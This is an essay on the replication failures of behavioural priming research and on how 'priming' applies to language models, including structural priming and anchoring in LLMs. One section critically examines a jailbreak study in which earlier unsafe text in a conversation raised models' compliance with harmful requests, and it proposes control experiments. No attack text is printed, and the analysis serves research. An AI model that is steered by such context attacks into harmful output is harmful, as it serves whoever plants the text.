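The failure to replicate "professor" priming is harder to dismiss than a failure in one laboratory, which could always be that laboratory's fault. Many laboratories tested the effect together, and one of its discoverers helped design the test.

In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people did better on a trivia quiz after thinking about a typical professor or about intelligence than after thinking about a soccer hooligan or about stupidity. In one experiment the gap was 13 percentage points on a 20-question quiz. In *Priming Intelligent Behavior* (2013), Shanks and colleagues reported nine studies with 475 people that failed to find the effect.

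O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, organised the larger test. Dijksterhuis and two colleagues first reran the experiment twice to settle the procedure. The overall gap was only 2 to 3 points, but men showed gaps of 9.3 and 7.6 points in the two runs, while women showed almost none. The organisers therefore asked every laboratory to recruit enough men and women to test for a difference between them, and fixed the analysis in advance.

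Forty laboratories took part, and 23 met all the conditions, with 4,493 participants between them. Participants spent five minutes writing about themselves as a professor or a hooligan and then answered 30 questions. The professor group's share of correct answers was 0.14 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −0.71 to 1.00), or about one extra correct answer for every 24 people. The gap was 0.01 points among men and 0.02 among women. The interval excluded zero in only two laboratories, and the hooligan group did better in both.

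Defenders of the effect could point to one result. Almost two thirds of the participants said afterwards that the writing and the quiz might be connected. Among the rest, the professor group scored 2.07 points higher, close to what Dijksterhuis and colleagues had found in their reruns. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the effect was larger in women than in men. When they added the other 17 laboratories, it shrank to 1.24 points, with an interval that included zero. Participants also answered the question about a connection after the quiz, so their answers could depend on which character they had imagined or how well they thought they had done. The people left in the two groups were therefore no longer a random split.

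### What Kahneman withdrew

Kahneman had told his readers that they had "no choice" but to accept the main conclusions of priming research. In September 2012, months after the Brussels study came out, he warned researchers in the field of a coming "train wreck" in an email since republished as *Kahneman's Open Letter to Priming Researchers*. He still called himself a believer, and was sceptical of replications by people new to such delicate experiments. He proposed that five established laboratories each choose a recent effect they trusted, then form a ring in which each repeated the next lab's study with a larger sample. The labs would visit one another to check the procedure and promise to publish the results, whatever they were. He thought four successes out of five would restore the field's reputation.

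He later said that the researchers had not responded with stronger evidence. In 2017 Schimmack and colleagues estimated the power of the studies cited in his priming chapter. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. The median across 31 studies was 57%. At that power, about 18 of the 31 should have given a significant result, but all 31 did. If every study had exactly 57% power, the chance of that happening would be about one in 37 million. Presumably, other studies had failed and gone unpublished, or researchers had adjusted their analyses until the results were significant.

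Kahneman replied in the comments under the post, and Retraction Watch confirmed with him that the reply was genuine (*I placed too much faith in underpowered studies*). He accepted the post's basic conclusions, though not necessarily its statistical method. The agreement among so many small studies had impressed him, but he now saw that it was evidence of missing results. He still thought that actions can be primed, because there was good evidence for each component: semantic priming, the processing of stimuli that people do not consciously see, and the tendency of thoughts to start movements. But he said the effects could not be as large or robust as his book had suggested.

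His remaining argument makes some effect on action plausible, but the influence must pass from "wrinkle" to old age, from old age to slowness and from slowness to walking, and it can weaken at every step. The building blocks don't imply that a measurable effect remains at the end.

### Hidden moderators

Defenders of behavioural priming say that the effects depend on context: the culture, the kind of participant, what the cue means to them, the experimenter's skill. On this view a failed replication reveals a moderator that nobody had noticed, and the original finding stands. The general point is sound. The word "hooligan" cannot prime much in someone who has never heard it. (O'Donnell and colleagues checked this, and found no clear effect among those who did know the word.)

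*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings, nearly all of them published by 2019. The original studies averaged 63 participants and an effect of 0.72 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Of the 18 replications whose teams included an original author, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 replications by other teams succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002.

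The split between the two sets of teams could arise because original authors have a rare skill, or because they have more freedom, or more reason, to find what they are looking for. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, limits that freedom, and only one of the 12 successes was preregistered. Independent teams may have preregistered more often, so comparing the two sets of teams cannot fully separate the two explanations.

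The results from the independent teams are more direct evidence against hidden moderators. If priming worked in some settings and not in others, some of the 52 attempts by more than 160 researchers should have found a favourable setting, and the results should have varied more than chance allows. Mac Giolla and colleagues found that chance alone accounted for practically all the variation. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* tested whether researchers' skill mattered, using a many-laboratory replication of a study that primed people with thoughts of commitment to a partner. Experienced researchers got the same size of effect as novices.

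Their review depends on which findings researchers chose to repeat. Those choices are not random, and researchers may prefer findings they already doubt. The review also left out studies in which each participant sees both kinds of prime.

### What publication bias does to a meta-analysis

The strongest quantitative evidence for priming comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) pooled 352 effects from 133 studies in which people were shown words related to an action or a goal. The average effect on behaviour was about 0.33 to 0.35 standard deviations, and they judged that selective publication had inflated it only slightly. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, pooled 351 studies and compared words that name an action, such as "go", with words that do not, such as "church". They concluded that the effect was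 real and survived the most advanced corrections for bias.

A literature could produce such an average even if the effect did not exist. Suppose researchers test a nonexistent effect in experiments with 60 participants each. One in 40 experiments will give a significant result in the predicted direction. Those experiments will show an average effect of about 0.6, because only a large difference reaches significance in a study of that size. If journals publish 25 such results and 20 ordinary null results, the average published effect is about 0.33.

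Producing 25 lucky results this way would take about 1,000 experiments, and it is hard to believe that so many were run. But if researchers can pick the best of five independent outcomes in each experiment, about 210 are enough. Flexible analysis and selective publication together do much more damage than either does alone.

Meta-analysts have methods for detecting and correcting this, but Mac Giolla and colleagues note that how well each method works depends on how common questionable practices were, which nobody knows. Professor priming is a reason to be cautious about such methods. In 2017 Lakens examined 18 p-values from published studies of it and concluded that they had the pattern a real effect produces. A year later, 23 laboratories tested for the effect and did not find it.

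The close replications also provide a check that does not rely on any correction. The replications that Mac Giolla and colleagues collected had a median of 126 participants. If the true effect were about 0.35, a study of that size would have roughly an even chance of detecting it, so about half of the 52 independent attempts should have succeeded. An average of 0.35 may still describe some of the studies in the meta-analyses, since few of them have been closely replicated, but it is not a believable estimate for the kind of finding that made the field famous.

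The two sides have not reached agreement since. Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, criticized the work of Dai and colleagues in two more posts in 2026. *Priming* (2026) repeats that selective reporting of small studies creates an illusion of robustness, and *Priming MAY Work* (2026) observes that priming studies have largely disappeared from social psychology journals while the old ones remain available for pooling. Schimmack is a partisan in the dispute, but the second observation matters for anyone borrowing the concept, because a researcher who looks up "priming" today will find hundreds of positive results that nobody has retracted.

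### Why semantic and structural priming held up

Semantic priming has passed the kind of test that professor priming failed. Buchanan and colleagues fixed their plan with the journal before collecting data, tested people in 19 languages and analysed 25,163 participants. People responded faster to related word pairs, and the size of the effect varied between languages. However, earlier studies had found that measurements for individual word pairs were unreliable, so one can be confident in the average effect but not in how much "doctor" speeds up the response to "nurse".

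Mahowald and colleagues pooled 73 articles on structural priming in 2016. Speakers who would otherwise use a sentence pattern half the time used it about 63% of the time after a prime, and about 77% when the prime and the new sentence also shared a word, such as the verb. Publication bias may have raised these figures too. But the effect appears with several sentence patterns and in several languages, and it is stronger when words are repeated, which researchers can use in theories of sentence production.

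Experimental design explains part of the difference. In a typical semantic priming experiment, each person responds to many word pairs, some related and some not, so researchers can compare responses within the same person. The walking experiment took one measurement from each person and compared two small groups, so ordinary differences in how fast students walk could easily hide or mimic an effect. Defenders and critics of social priming agree that this difference in design helps predict which results replicate. Some behavioural effects may still exist but be too small for the usual experiments to detect.

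### Lessons for borrowing the word

Semantic priming made behavioural priming seem more credible than its own evidence justified. The two share a name and a first step, the activation of related concepts, and Kahneman saw no reason to draw a sharp line between priming thoughts and priming actions. But a 25-millisecond difference in responding to a word is not evidence for a one-second difference in walking time. The same mistake could be made with language models. A model's reuse of recent sentence patterns does not support the claim that a cue "primed" it to drop its safety rules. The collapse of behavioural priming also does not settle whether findings on anchoring, request techniques or dissonance hold up, because these have their own replication records.

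Researchers in this field also had a great deal of freedom in how they designed and analysed studies. Kahneman pointed out in his letter that every priming study involves inventing a new experimental situation. Another experiment in the 1996 paper tested whether words about rudeness made students quicker to interrupt a conversation. The planned measure was the waiting time, but 21 of the 34 students never interrupted within the ten-minute limit, so Bargh and colleagues also analysed the percentage who interrupted. They had a good reason to add this measure, reported that they had done so, and found support for their hypothesis on both measures. But when a whole literature involves such choices, a reader cannot tell how many alternatives the researchers tried.

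Psychologists often preferred conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different cue or outcome, to exact repeats. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* warns that this practice can worsen publication bias. A conceptual replication that works counts as support for the theory, but if it fails, the researcher can blame the changes and leave the result unpublished. Papers on attacks against language models are open to the same problem, since each tends to use its own wording, models and judge.

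A moderator proposed after a failed replication is a revision of the theory, so it needs the fresh test that Cronbach and Meehl asked for. The proposed difference between men and women in professor priming was tested this way and did not hold up. Doyen and colleagues also properly tested the effect of experimenters' expectations, by manipulating them. Nobody has done a comparable test of the suspicion that participants had seen through the professor study.

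The theory behind these findings ruled out very little. Bargh and colleagues noted that primes can have the opposite effect on people's judgements when people are aware of a possible influence. If the same is true of behaviour, slow walking would confirm the theory, fast walking could mean that the students had noticed the influence, and no difference could mean that some had noticed and others had not. Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg suggested that professor priming could raise scores through better strategies, harder concentration or greater confidence, and a higher score fits any of these explanations.

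The 1996 paper did contain one testable idea. To explain why flashing pictures of Pepsi in a cinema does not make people buy it, Bargh and colleagues suggested that such a picture activates the idea of the drink, whereas their primes activated traits that include ways of behaving. Taken strictly, this implies that pictures of money or classrooms should do little. Researchers later reported that money made people less helpful and that pictures of classrooms made them more willing to support school funding. The field took these results as further successes for priming, although they could have counted against the 1996 explanation.

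Researchers who claim that context primes a language model to comply can make that claim more exact by specifying which cues should have no effect, and whether the influence should fade over a few sentences, as activation does, or persist, as learning does. They can then insert unrelated text between the cue and the request and measure whether the influence fades.

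## Priming in language models

Psychologists test whether "doctor" primes "nurse" by timing people's responses. Researchers can measure priming more directly in a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. They can change an earlier sentence and calculate how much the probability of a later one changes. Most of this work concerns grammar. It defines "priming" strictly enough to test the claim that earlier text primes a model to drop its safety rules.

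### A formula for the priming effect

Researchers call the pattern of "gave her a book" the double-object pattern and that of "gave a book to her" the prepositional pattern. To measure structural priming, researchers take a target sentence in one pattern and put one of two primes before it. Both primes describe the same event, but only one has the target's pattern. The priming effect is

priming effect = log P(target | matching prime) − log P(target | non-matching prime)

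where P(target | prime) is the probability of the target when the prime comes before it. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.012 after the matching prime and 0.008 after the other. With natural logarithms, the effect is log 0.012 − log 0.008 = log 1.5, or about 0.41. The matching prime has made the target one and a half times as probable. An effect of zero means that the pattern of the prime made no difference.

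*Structural Persistence in Language Models* (Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) introduced this measure. Real sentences are far less probable than the ones in the example. Those in the paper's corpus had an average probability of about 10^−18. Logarithms make such small numbers easier to work with. They also turn the probability of a sentence, which is a product over its tokens, into a sum, so researchers can see which words contribute to the effect.

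The target is the same in both terms, so the subtraction removes the model's baseline probability for that sentence, but it doesn't remove a general effect of the prime. Suppose a double-object prime raises the log probability of every later sentence about giving by 0.5 more than a prepositional prime does. The formula then gives +0.5 for double-object targets, which looks like priming, but −0.5 for prepositional ones. Sinclair and colleagues call this biased priming and do not count it as evidence that the model has detected the shared pattern. Researchers therefore have to test both kinds of target.

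The formula also works for semantic priming, with "nurse" as the target and "doctor" and "bread" as the primes. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz tested BERT, an early language model, with such materials in 2020 and, according to *Patterns of Priming in Production*, found that related words in the context systematically changed the model's predictions. Digutsch and Kosinski reported in 2023 that overlap in meaning predicted semantic activation more strongly in GPT-3 than in people.

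### Early results with fixed sentences

Sinclair and colleagues built a corpus of about 1.3 million pairs of primes and targets. In the strictest set of sentences about giving, the prime and target share no words, not even "a" or "the", and people don't associate the words in one with the words in the other. For example, "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" comes before "The professor sent the tea to the band". GPT-2 Large (2019) assigned the target a higher probability after a prime with the same structure than after one with the alternative structure in 65.4% of cases for the prepositional pattern and 72.1% for the double-object pattern. Without priming, the figure would be about 50%.

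Only two of the eleven models tested showed a positive priming effect in both directions, for sentences about giving as well as for active and passive sentences. Others leaned towards one pattern whatever the target. The effect in GPT-2 Large also depended on meaning. After grammatical but nonsensical sentences such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", it disappeared for prepositional targets and shrank for double-object ones. People, by contrast, show similar priming after nonsensical and sensible sentences.

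Sinclair and colleagues also varied the distance between prime and target. They placed the prime at different points in a four-sentence context and filled the other positions with neutral sentences, such as "you might come". The effect weakened as the prime moved further back, and it fell sharply for sentences about giving. The context was always the same length, so length cannot explain the decline. In a second test, the effect grew as they added matching primes, up to five. This result is harder to interpret because they compared each series with a single non-matching prime, so part of the growth could come from the longer context.

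Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, repeated the basic test on larger models, including Llama 2 and Mistral and their chat versions. Only 26 to 38% of the strictest items showed a positive effect in both directions. They measured the effect word by word and found one reason. Both versions of a target begin with the same words ("The girl gave the"), so a prime that raises the score of those words in one version lowers it by the same amount in the other. The sentence pattern can't matter until the next word, which names either the recipient or the thing given. When the researchers counted only the words from that point on, the two directions conflicted less.

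When the two sentences in a pair shared words, the priming effect was stronger and more balanced in every model. Repeated words rather than repeated patterns could therefore account for some of the effect, but results from the strictest pairs show that they do not account for all of it. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) found priming even when the two sentences were in different languages.

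The models most likely learned this habit from their training text, since people repeat sentence patterns when they write and talk. Sinclair and colleagues also tested two older networks trained on shuffled sentences, so that neighbouring sentences were unrelated. Neither showed a notable priming effect. But the older networks also had a different design, and the researchers knew of no network of that design trained on unshuffled text, so they could not tell which difference mattered.

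### Priming in what models write

A higher probability for a fixed sentence does not guarantee that a model will write one like it, because the model can continue in many other ways. In September 2026, Pucci, Li and Sinclair tested what models write in *Patterns of Priming in Production*. They gave seven base models (1.7 to 9 billion parameters, with no instruction tuning) the start of a sentence, such as "The student sent the", and let each model finish it. Another network, trained for the task, labelled the pattern of each completion.

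The researchers varied what came before the unfinished sentence. Averaged over the seven models, the shares of completions with each pattern were:

| Text before the unfinished sentence | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence with neither pattern | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| An unrelated sentence with the other pattern | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| An unrelated sentence with the same pattern | 27.3% | 9.0% |
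| A related sentence with the same pattern | 33.3% | 21.2% |

How large the priming effect appears depends on the choice of control. A prepositional prime adds 18 percentage points to prepositional completions (first and fourth rows), but a double-object prime also adds nearly 11. Those points come from reading about any transfer, so only about 7 come from the shared pattern. For double-object completions, a double-object prime adds 6 points and a prepositional prime adds less than 2.

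The effect sizes show the same thing. Cohen's h expresses the difference between two proportions on a common scale, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. For prepositional completions, h ranged across the models from 0.38 to 0.57 compared with no prime, but only from 0.09 to 0.26 compared with a prime in the other pattern. For double-object completions, h ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 compared with a prime in the other pattern.

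In the last row, the unfinished sentence continues the story. For example, after a man receives a toy, the next sentence might begin "The man sent the". This coherence more than doubled the rate of double-object completions and raised the prepositional rate in all seven models, though not reliably in one of them. But the researchers created coherence by repeating a noun, so the two always occurred together. *The lexical boost in structural priming* (2026) found that, in people, repeating the verb strengthened priming but repeating the subject noun did not. If repeating a noun does strengthen priming in models, it could explain part of the increase.

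Completions that reused the prime's pattern also reused more of its words. Even after unrelated primes, word overlap was about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations higher in completions with the pattern than in those without it. Part of this correlation could be automatic, because a completion with the prepositional pattern needs a word like "to", which the prime may already contain. But the models were not just copying the prime's sequence of word types, since most of the matching completions were longer than the prime.

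The automatic labels should be treated with some caution. The labelling network agreed with human annotators on 86 to 90% of completions, but most completions have neither pattern and are easier to label. For one model, only half of the completions the network labelled prepositional were correct. The researchers therefore labelled 2,700 completions from three of the models by hand. On average, the prepositional rate rose from 7.7% with no prime to 18.7% after an unrelated matching prime, though only one model's rise was reliable on its own. The double-object rate was 19.3% after a related prime but only 6.7% after an unrelated matching one, close to the 6.3% after a sentence with neither pattern. The hand labels therefore support structural priming from unrelated text only for the prepositional pattern.

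### Where models resemble people and where they do not

In people, a surprising prime has a larger effect than an expected one, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. For example, "give" usually takes the double-object pattern, so "gave a book to her" primes the prepositional pattern more than "gave her a book" primes the double-object pattern. A system that learns from its errors would produce this effect, because a worse prediction leads to a larger correction. Activation left over from the prime would not, because the amount left over does not depend on how surprising the prime was.

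Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested models for the effect with 22 verbs and 92,400 pairs of sentences that shared no content words. They found no effect in GPT-2. Llama 2's results were in the expected direction but mostly too noisy to trust. GPT-3 showed the effect clearly when the recipient was a pronoun. After a prepositional prime, its preference for the prepositional pattern was about 8 percentage points lower if the prime's verb always took that pattern than if it never did (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 12.1 points).

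Zhou and colleagues conclude that models compute something like an error signal while processing text, even though their weights do not change. Jumelet and colleagues also found that surprising primes had larger effects, but they point out that models could learn this pattern from human writing, where people's own priming makes an unusual pattern especially likely to recur. Such a model would behave as if it learned from errors without calculating any. Adding activations to Llama 2 did not reproduce the effect, so its internal cause remains unknown.

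Whether rarer structures are easier to prime when models write depends on the scale. In the table above, a matching prime adds 7.4 percentage points to prepositional completions and 4.7 to the rarer double-object ones. The order reverses when the same averages are put into the priming formula, which gives 0.32 for prepositional completions and 0.74 for double-object ones. Neither scale is wrong, but researchers who claim this effect need to say which scale they mean.

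Similar meanings and repeated verbs strengthen priming in models, as they do in people. Repeating "to" or "the" has little effect on human structural priming, but Jumelet and colleagues found that shared prepositions and determiners were among the strongest predictors of priming in models. Models also responded more to double-object primes, whereas people usually respond more to prepositional ones. We therefore cannot infer from human priming results which features of a prompt will affect a model without testing this separately.

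Instruction tuning does not remove the tendency to reuse sentence patterns. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Reuse Human Syntax More Than Humans Do*, Eberstadt (2026) had sixteen open-weight models replace one speaker's turns in conversations between people. Instruction-tuned models reused the other speaker's grammar more than people did.

Semantic priming in people fades within seconds, but time alone does not weaken priming in a model. Whether a user replies to a chatbot after a second or a week, the model calculates the same probabilities from the same text, unless the system adds something like the date. Only the amount and content of the text that follows can weaken the influence of earlier text, which disappears when that earlier text leaves the context.

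### The claim that earlier text primes a model to comply

In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) define contextual priming as the covert influence of earlier stimuli on later judgements. They argue that unsafe text earlier in a conversation primes a model to produce more of it, and describe this as a psychological vulnerability that safety training overlooks.

Their foundations in psychology include Neely's 1977 work on semantic priming, an effect that has held up well, and the 1996 paper by Bargh and colleagues, whose walking-speed result independent researchers could not reproduce. Miao and colleagues add two studies of consumers, in which French music drew shoppers towards French wine and a glimpse of the Apple logo made people more creative. None of this is direct evidence about language models. At most it suggests a hypothesis, and the evidence for it has to come from the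 experiments on models.

With one attempt per request, eight models complied with an average of 78.8% of harmful requests when the context included the earlier unsafe text and a closing request that referred to it. When the researchers removed both at once, the average was 48.5%.

This is good evidence that the context affected compliance. Putting the two rates into the priming formula gives log 0.788 − log 0.485, or about 0.49. But the formula's second term requires a non-matching prime, and the second rate was measured with the earlier text removed and not replaced. None of the paper's main comparisons used an unrelated or harmless text as a control. This matters because, in the grammar experiments, more than half of the apparent effect of a matching prime on prepositional completions also appeared after a non-matching one.

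Removing the closing request as well makes the difference harder to interpret, because it changes the final question to the model. The earlier text may also supply material for an answer, which would not be priming, just as a person who copies from an open textbook gives a fuller answer than one who works from memory. GPT-4o's replies repeated few word sequences from the earlier text, so literal copying is unlikely to be the main explanation. But as Miao and colleagues acknowledge, that comparison measures wording and cannot show whether the ideas were new.

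The scoring also grouped weaker answers with refusals. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how harmful it was and how well it served the request, and only a 5 counted as success. Suppose a model gives a vague answer without the earlier text and scores 4, then gives a detailed answer with it and scores 5. The compliance rate rises, although the model refused neither time. To show that priming weakened the model's refusals, researchers would have to measure refusals separately from answer quality.

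Miao and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation. They say that earlier attacks by other researchers, including one that fills the context with many examples, exploit a model's preference for coherent continuations. The same preference could explain their own result, and their main comparisons do not separate it from priming. They suggest training models to refuse in contexts like the ones they tested, which would make just as much sense if the models were only continuing a text consistently.

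### Does "priming" add anything to "the context changed the output"?

A model can respond to earlier text because that text is evidence about what comes next. Suppose that in text like its training data, an assistant goes on to answer a certain request in 10% of conversations. Suppose also that a certain kind of earlier text is six times as common in those conversations as in the rest. By Bayes' theorem, once that text has appeared, the chance of an answer is

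(0.10 × 6) / (0.10 × 6 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.40

Accurate prediction alone, or plain context-following, can therefore produce a rise of 30 percentage points, about the size that Miao and colleagues found. Context-following may also account for structural priming in models, since sentence patterns tend to recur. This hardly matters for research on structural priming, where "priming" is mostly the name of an effect that researchers have defined and measured. But if priming is meant to explain why a model stopped following its safety rules, it needs to predict something that context-following does not.

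Human priming works without intention, which suggests that a prime should have some influence even when it carries no information about what should come next. Researchers could test this by putting unsafe text in the context and stating clearly that it comes from an unrelated conversation and has no bearing on the request. This label should remove most of the text's influence if the model follows the context, but much of the influence should remain if the text works by activating related ideas.

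This test alone is not enough, because text that the model has been told to disregard can still supply material for an answer. A harmless text on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary, would help to separate activation from material. The table shows what each account predicts for compliance, compared with a harmless text on another topic:

| Earlier text | Related ideas become active | The model follows the context | The text supplies material |
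|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, same topic | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Unsafe, another topic | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| Unsafe, same topic | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Unsafe, same topic, labelled as irrelevant | Still rises | Little change | Still rises |

Miao and colleagues tested only the third kind of text, for which all three accounts predict the same result. More than one account can be true at once, and the sizes of the differences would then show how much each contributes.

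The predictions hold only if the texts are otherwise matched and the closing request stays the same. Each condition also needs many different texts, much as Sinclair and colleagues paired every target with ten primes. The harmless text on the same topic might make the request look legitimate, in which case context-following would also predict a rise. To check for this, human readers could rate how legitimate each conversation seems before anyone runs it on a model.

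The researchers should also test the opposite direction, as the grammar experiments did. If earlier unsafe text makes compliance more likely, an earlier refusal of a similar request should make it less likely. If both raise compliance, which would be the equivalent of biased priming, the cause is something they share, such as a longer conversation.

Researchers could also test the effect of distance by varying the length and content of what separates the earlier unsafe text from the request. For a given length, the inserted words could either continue the conversation or clearly start a new one. If the effect comes from activation that fades with each new sentence, it should weaken by about the same amount in both cases. If the model is following context, the effect should drop much more after the new start, because the earlier text is then poorer evidence about what comes next. To keep total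 length constant, researchers could move the unsafe text to different positions within a context of fixed size.

If surprising text had a larger effect on a model than expected text (the inverse frequency effect), that would help to rule out simple leftover activation, but it would not distinguish learning from accurate prediction. An error-driven process would produce the larger effect, but so would updating by Bayes' theorem, because a cue that seldom appears in ordinary conversations can be strong evidence that the current one is different.

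Researchers could test whether "priming" refers to one thing in language models by measuring both structural priming, the tendency to reuse recent sentence patterns, and the effect of earlier unsafe text in a few dozen models. They should use several wordings for each measure. If both effects reflect a general susceptibility to priming, models that reuse sentence patterns more should also be more affected by unsafe text, even after allowing for differences in size and in how often they refuse ordinary harmful requests. If the two measures are unrelated, the evidence for structural priming does not support the claim that priming explains safety failures.

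## Anchoring

Anchoring has replicated much better than behavioural priming, and in 2026 researchers traced a version of it to pathways inside language models. Almost all of this evidence concerns numerical estimates rather than refusals, so it helps to explain jailbreaks only if part of a model's decision to refuse behaves like a numerical estimate that an earlier number can shift.

### The human effect

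Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

To compare results across questions, psychologists use the anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995:

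anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel this gives 20/55, or about 0.36. The index is 0 if the anchor made no difference and 1 if the estimates moved as far as the anchors did, as they would if people just repeated the anchors.

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), the first "Many Labs" project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten effects, including anchoring, replicated consistently. Priming people with a flag or money had no reliable effect. Most effects were smaller than in the original studies, but anchoring was larger. People put the height of Everest at 11,800 feet on average after reading that it was more than 2,000 feet, and at 34,500 feet after reading that it was less than 45,500. If we use means instead of medians, the project's four anchoring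 questions give indices between 0.25 and 0.52.

However, these anchors were not arbitrary. Participants read a true statement about the mountain and could reasonably take it as a hint, since people seldom mention that a mountain is below 45,500 feet unless its height is fairly close to that.

The evidence is weaker for incidental anchors, which are numbers that people see but do not compare with anything. In 2008 Critcher and Gilovich reported that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. In 2020 David Shanks and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce effects of this kind. Shanks's team had also failed to find professor priming.

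### Three explanations for one effect

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible value, so they stop too soon. Someone who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible would stop at 45% when adjusting down from 65%, and at 25% when adjusting up from 10%.

Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different process in 1997, called selective accessibility. To decide whether the true figure is above or below 65%, people consider whether it could be 65%. This brings to mind facts that fit a high figure, such as how many African countries they can name, and those facts are still easy to recall when they make their estimate. This account is close to semantic priming.

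In 2012 Frederick and Mochon suggested that the anchor changes how people use the scale but not what they believe, an effect they called scale distortion. The number 30 seems small after someone has thought about 65, so a person who believes the share is "modest" may write 40 instead.

Each account explains some evidence that the others do not explain well. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, summarise the case against adjustment: warnings and rewards for accuracy do not reliably reduce anchoring, and it also occurs with plausible anchors, from which nobody needs to adjust. But rewards do reduce anchoring when people come up with the starting point themselves, as adjustment would predict. Wong and Kwong (2000) found that anchors of 7,300 metres and 7.3 kilometres had different effects. The two lengths are equal and should bring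 the same facts to mind, so this result favours an account in which the numeral itself matters.

Several processes may therefore produce the effect. Psychologists can be confident that anchoring happens without agreeing on why it happens, so a researcher who attributes a model's behaviour to "anchoring" has not yet proposed a mechanism.

### When a number is evidence

A number in a prompt can move a model's estimate for a good reason. Suppose a reader combines their own estimate with a hint, and that the errors of the two are independent. The most accurate average gives the hint a weight of

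w = V_own / (V_own + V_hint)

where V is the variance of each one's errors. The anchoring index of such a reader equals w. It is close to 0 for a reader who knows the answer and close to 1 for a reader who knows nothing, so an index of 0.5 is no proof of bias. A spin of a wheel is different. It carries no information about the answer, so V_hint is infinite and w should be 0 however ignorant the reader is.

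Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found both extremes in one model, gpt-oss-120B. Its median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented commodities, where it roughly repeated the anchor. Bose points out that this may have been rational, because the anchor was the only information available about an invented quantity. People fall in between, with an index of about 0.49. Testing whether the model ever does too would require questions whose answers it partly knows.

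Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on 60 questions that first asked the model to compare the answer with an anchor, and on 40 that followed an irrelevant number, such as the number of socks in a drawer. By their criteria, the comparison affected GPT-4o's answers on 36.7% of questions, and the irrelevant number affected them on 12.8%. For Qwen3-235B the figures were 33.3% and 5.0%. Irrelevant numbers also affect people less than comparisons do. The two smallest models showed the opposite pattern, and Llama-3.2-1B changed its answers on 67.5% of the questions with irrelevant numbers. But the measure for those questions counts changes away from the number as well as toward it.

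Anchoring does at least seem distinct from general suggestibility. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested several biases in seven models, and anchoring was the only one that ran in the human direction on average. In Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B went along with a unanimous wrong majority in 83.3% of trials when the prompt described the task as a conformity experiment, and never did otherwise. Naming the experiment hardly changed anchoring. Studies of jailbreaks usually lack this kind of discriminant evidence.

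The two studies that looked at reasoning disagree about whether it reduces anchoring. The models that write out their reasoning had the lowest rates of anchoring in Huang and colleagues' tests, but they also differed from the others in size and training. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* varied the amount of reasoning and found that more of it did not help. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering slightly reduced anchoring on all five test items, but with so few items the reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

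### Shifts in probability and the problem of a famous experiment

Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment appears in many textbooks, so a model may recall their result. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, therefore ran the original question only as a check and left it out of the totals. The main analysis used five similar questions, such as ones about Asian or French-speaking countries in the UN, first with anchors of 10 and 65 and then with other pairs 55 apart.

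This precaution is of limited help because the new questions still featured a random number, a comparison and a percentage of countries in the UN, so a model could recognise the experiment and apply what it had learned about the original. Bose's invented commodities guard better against recall, but they also leave the model without knowledge that could counteract the anchor.

Valencia-Clavijo did not sample answers. The study calculated the log probability of every answer from "0%" to "100%", rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, and took their average:

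expected answer = Σ i × p_i, for i from 0 to 100

This method can detect a shift too small to change the model's most likely answer. In six older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, the higher anchor usually raised the expected answer. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across models was 7.17 percentage points. The 20-point shift in humans comes from a single question, so the comparison is rough.

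Valencia-Clavijo also estimated how much the anchor contributed to the answers' log probabilities by removing the prompt's four parts in every combination and averaging the difference that adding the anchor made. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor often raised the expected answer while contributing less than the low anchor did. This can happen because the contribution is averaged over all 101 answers. An anchor that makes high percentages more likely and low ones less likely by the same amount raises the expected answer but leaves that average unchanged. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim to have found a mechanism, which would require measurements inside the model.

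### Tracing an irrelevant number through a model

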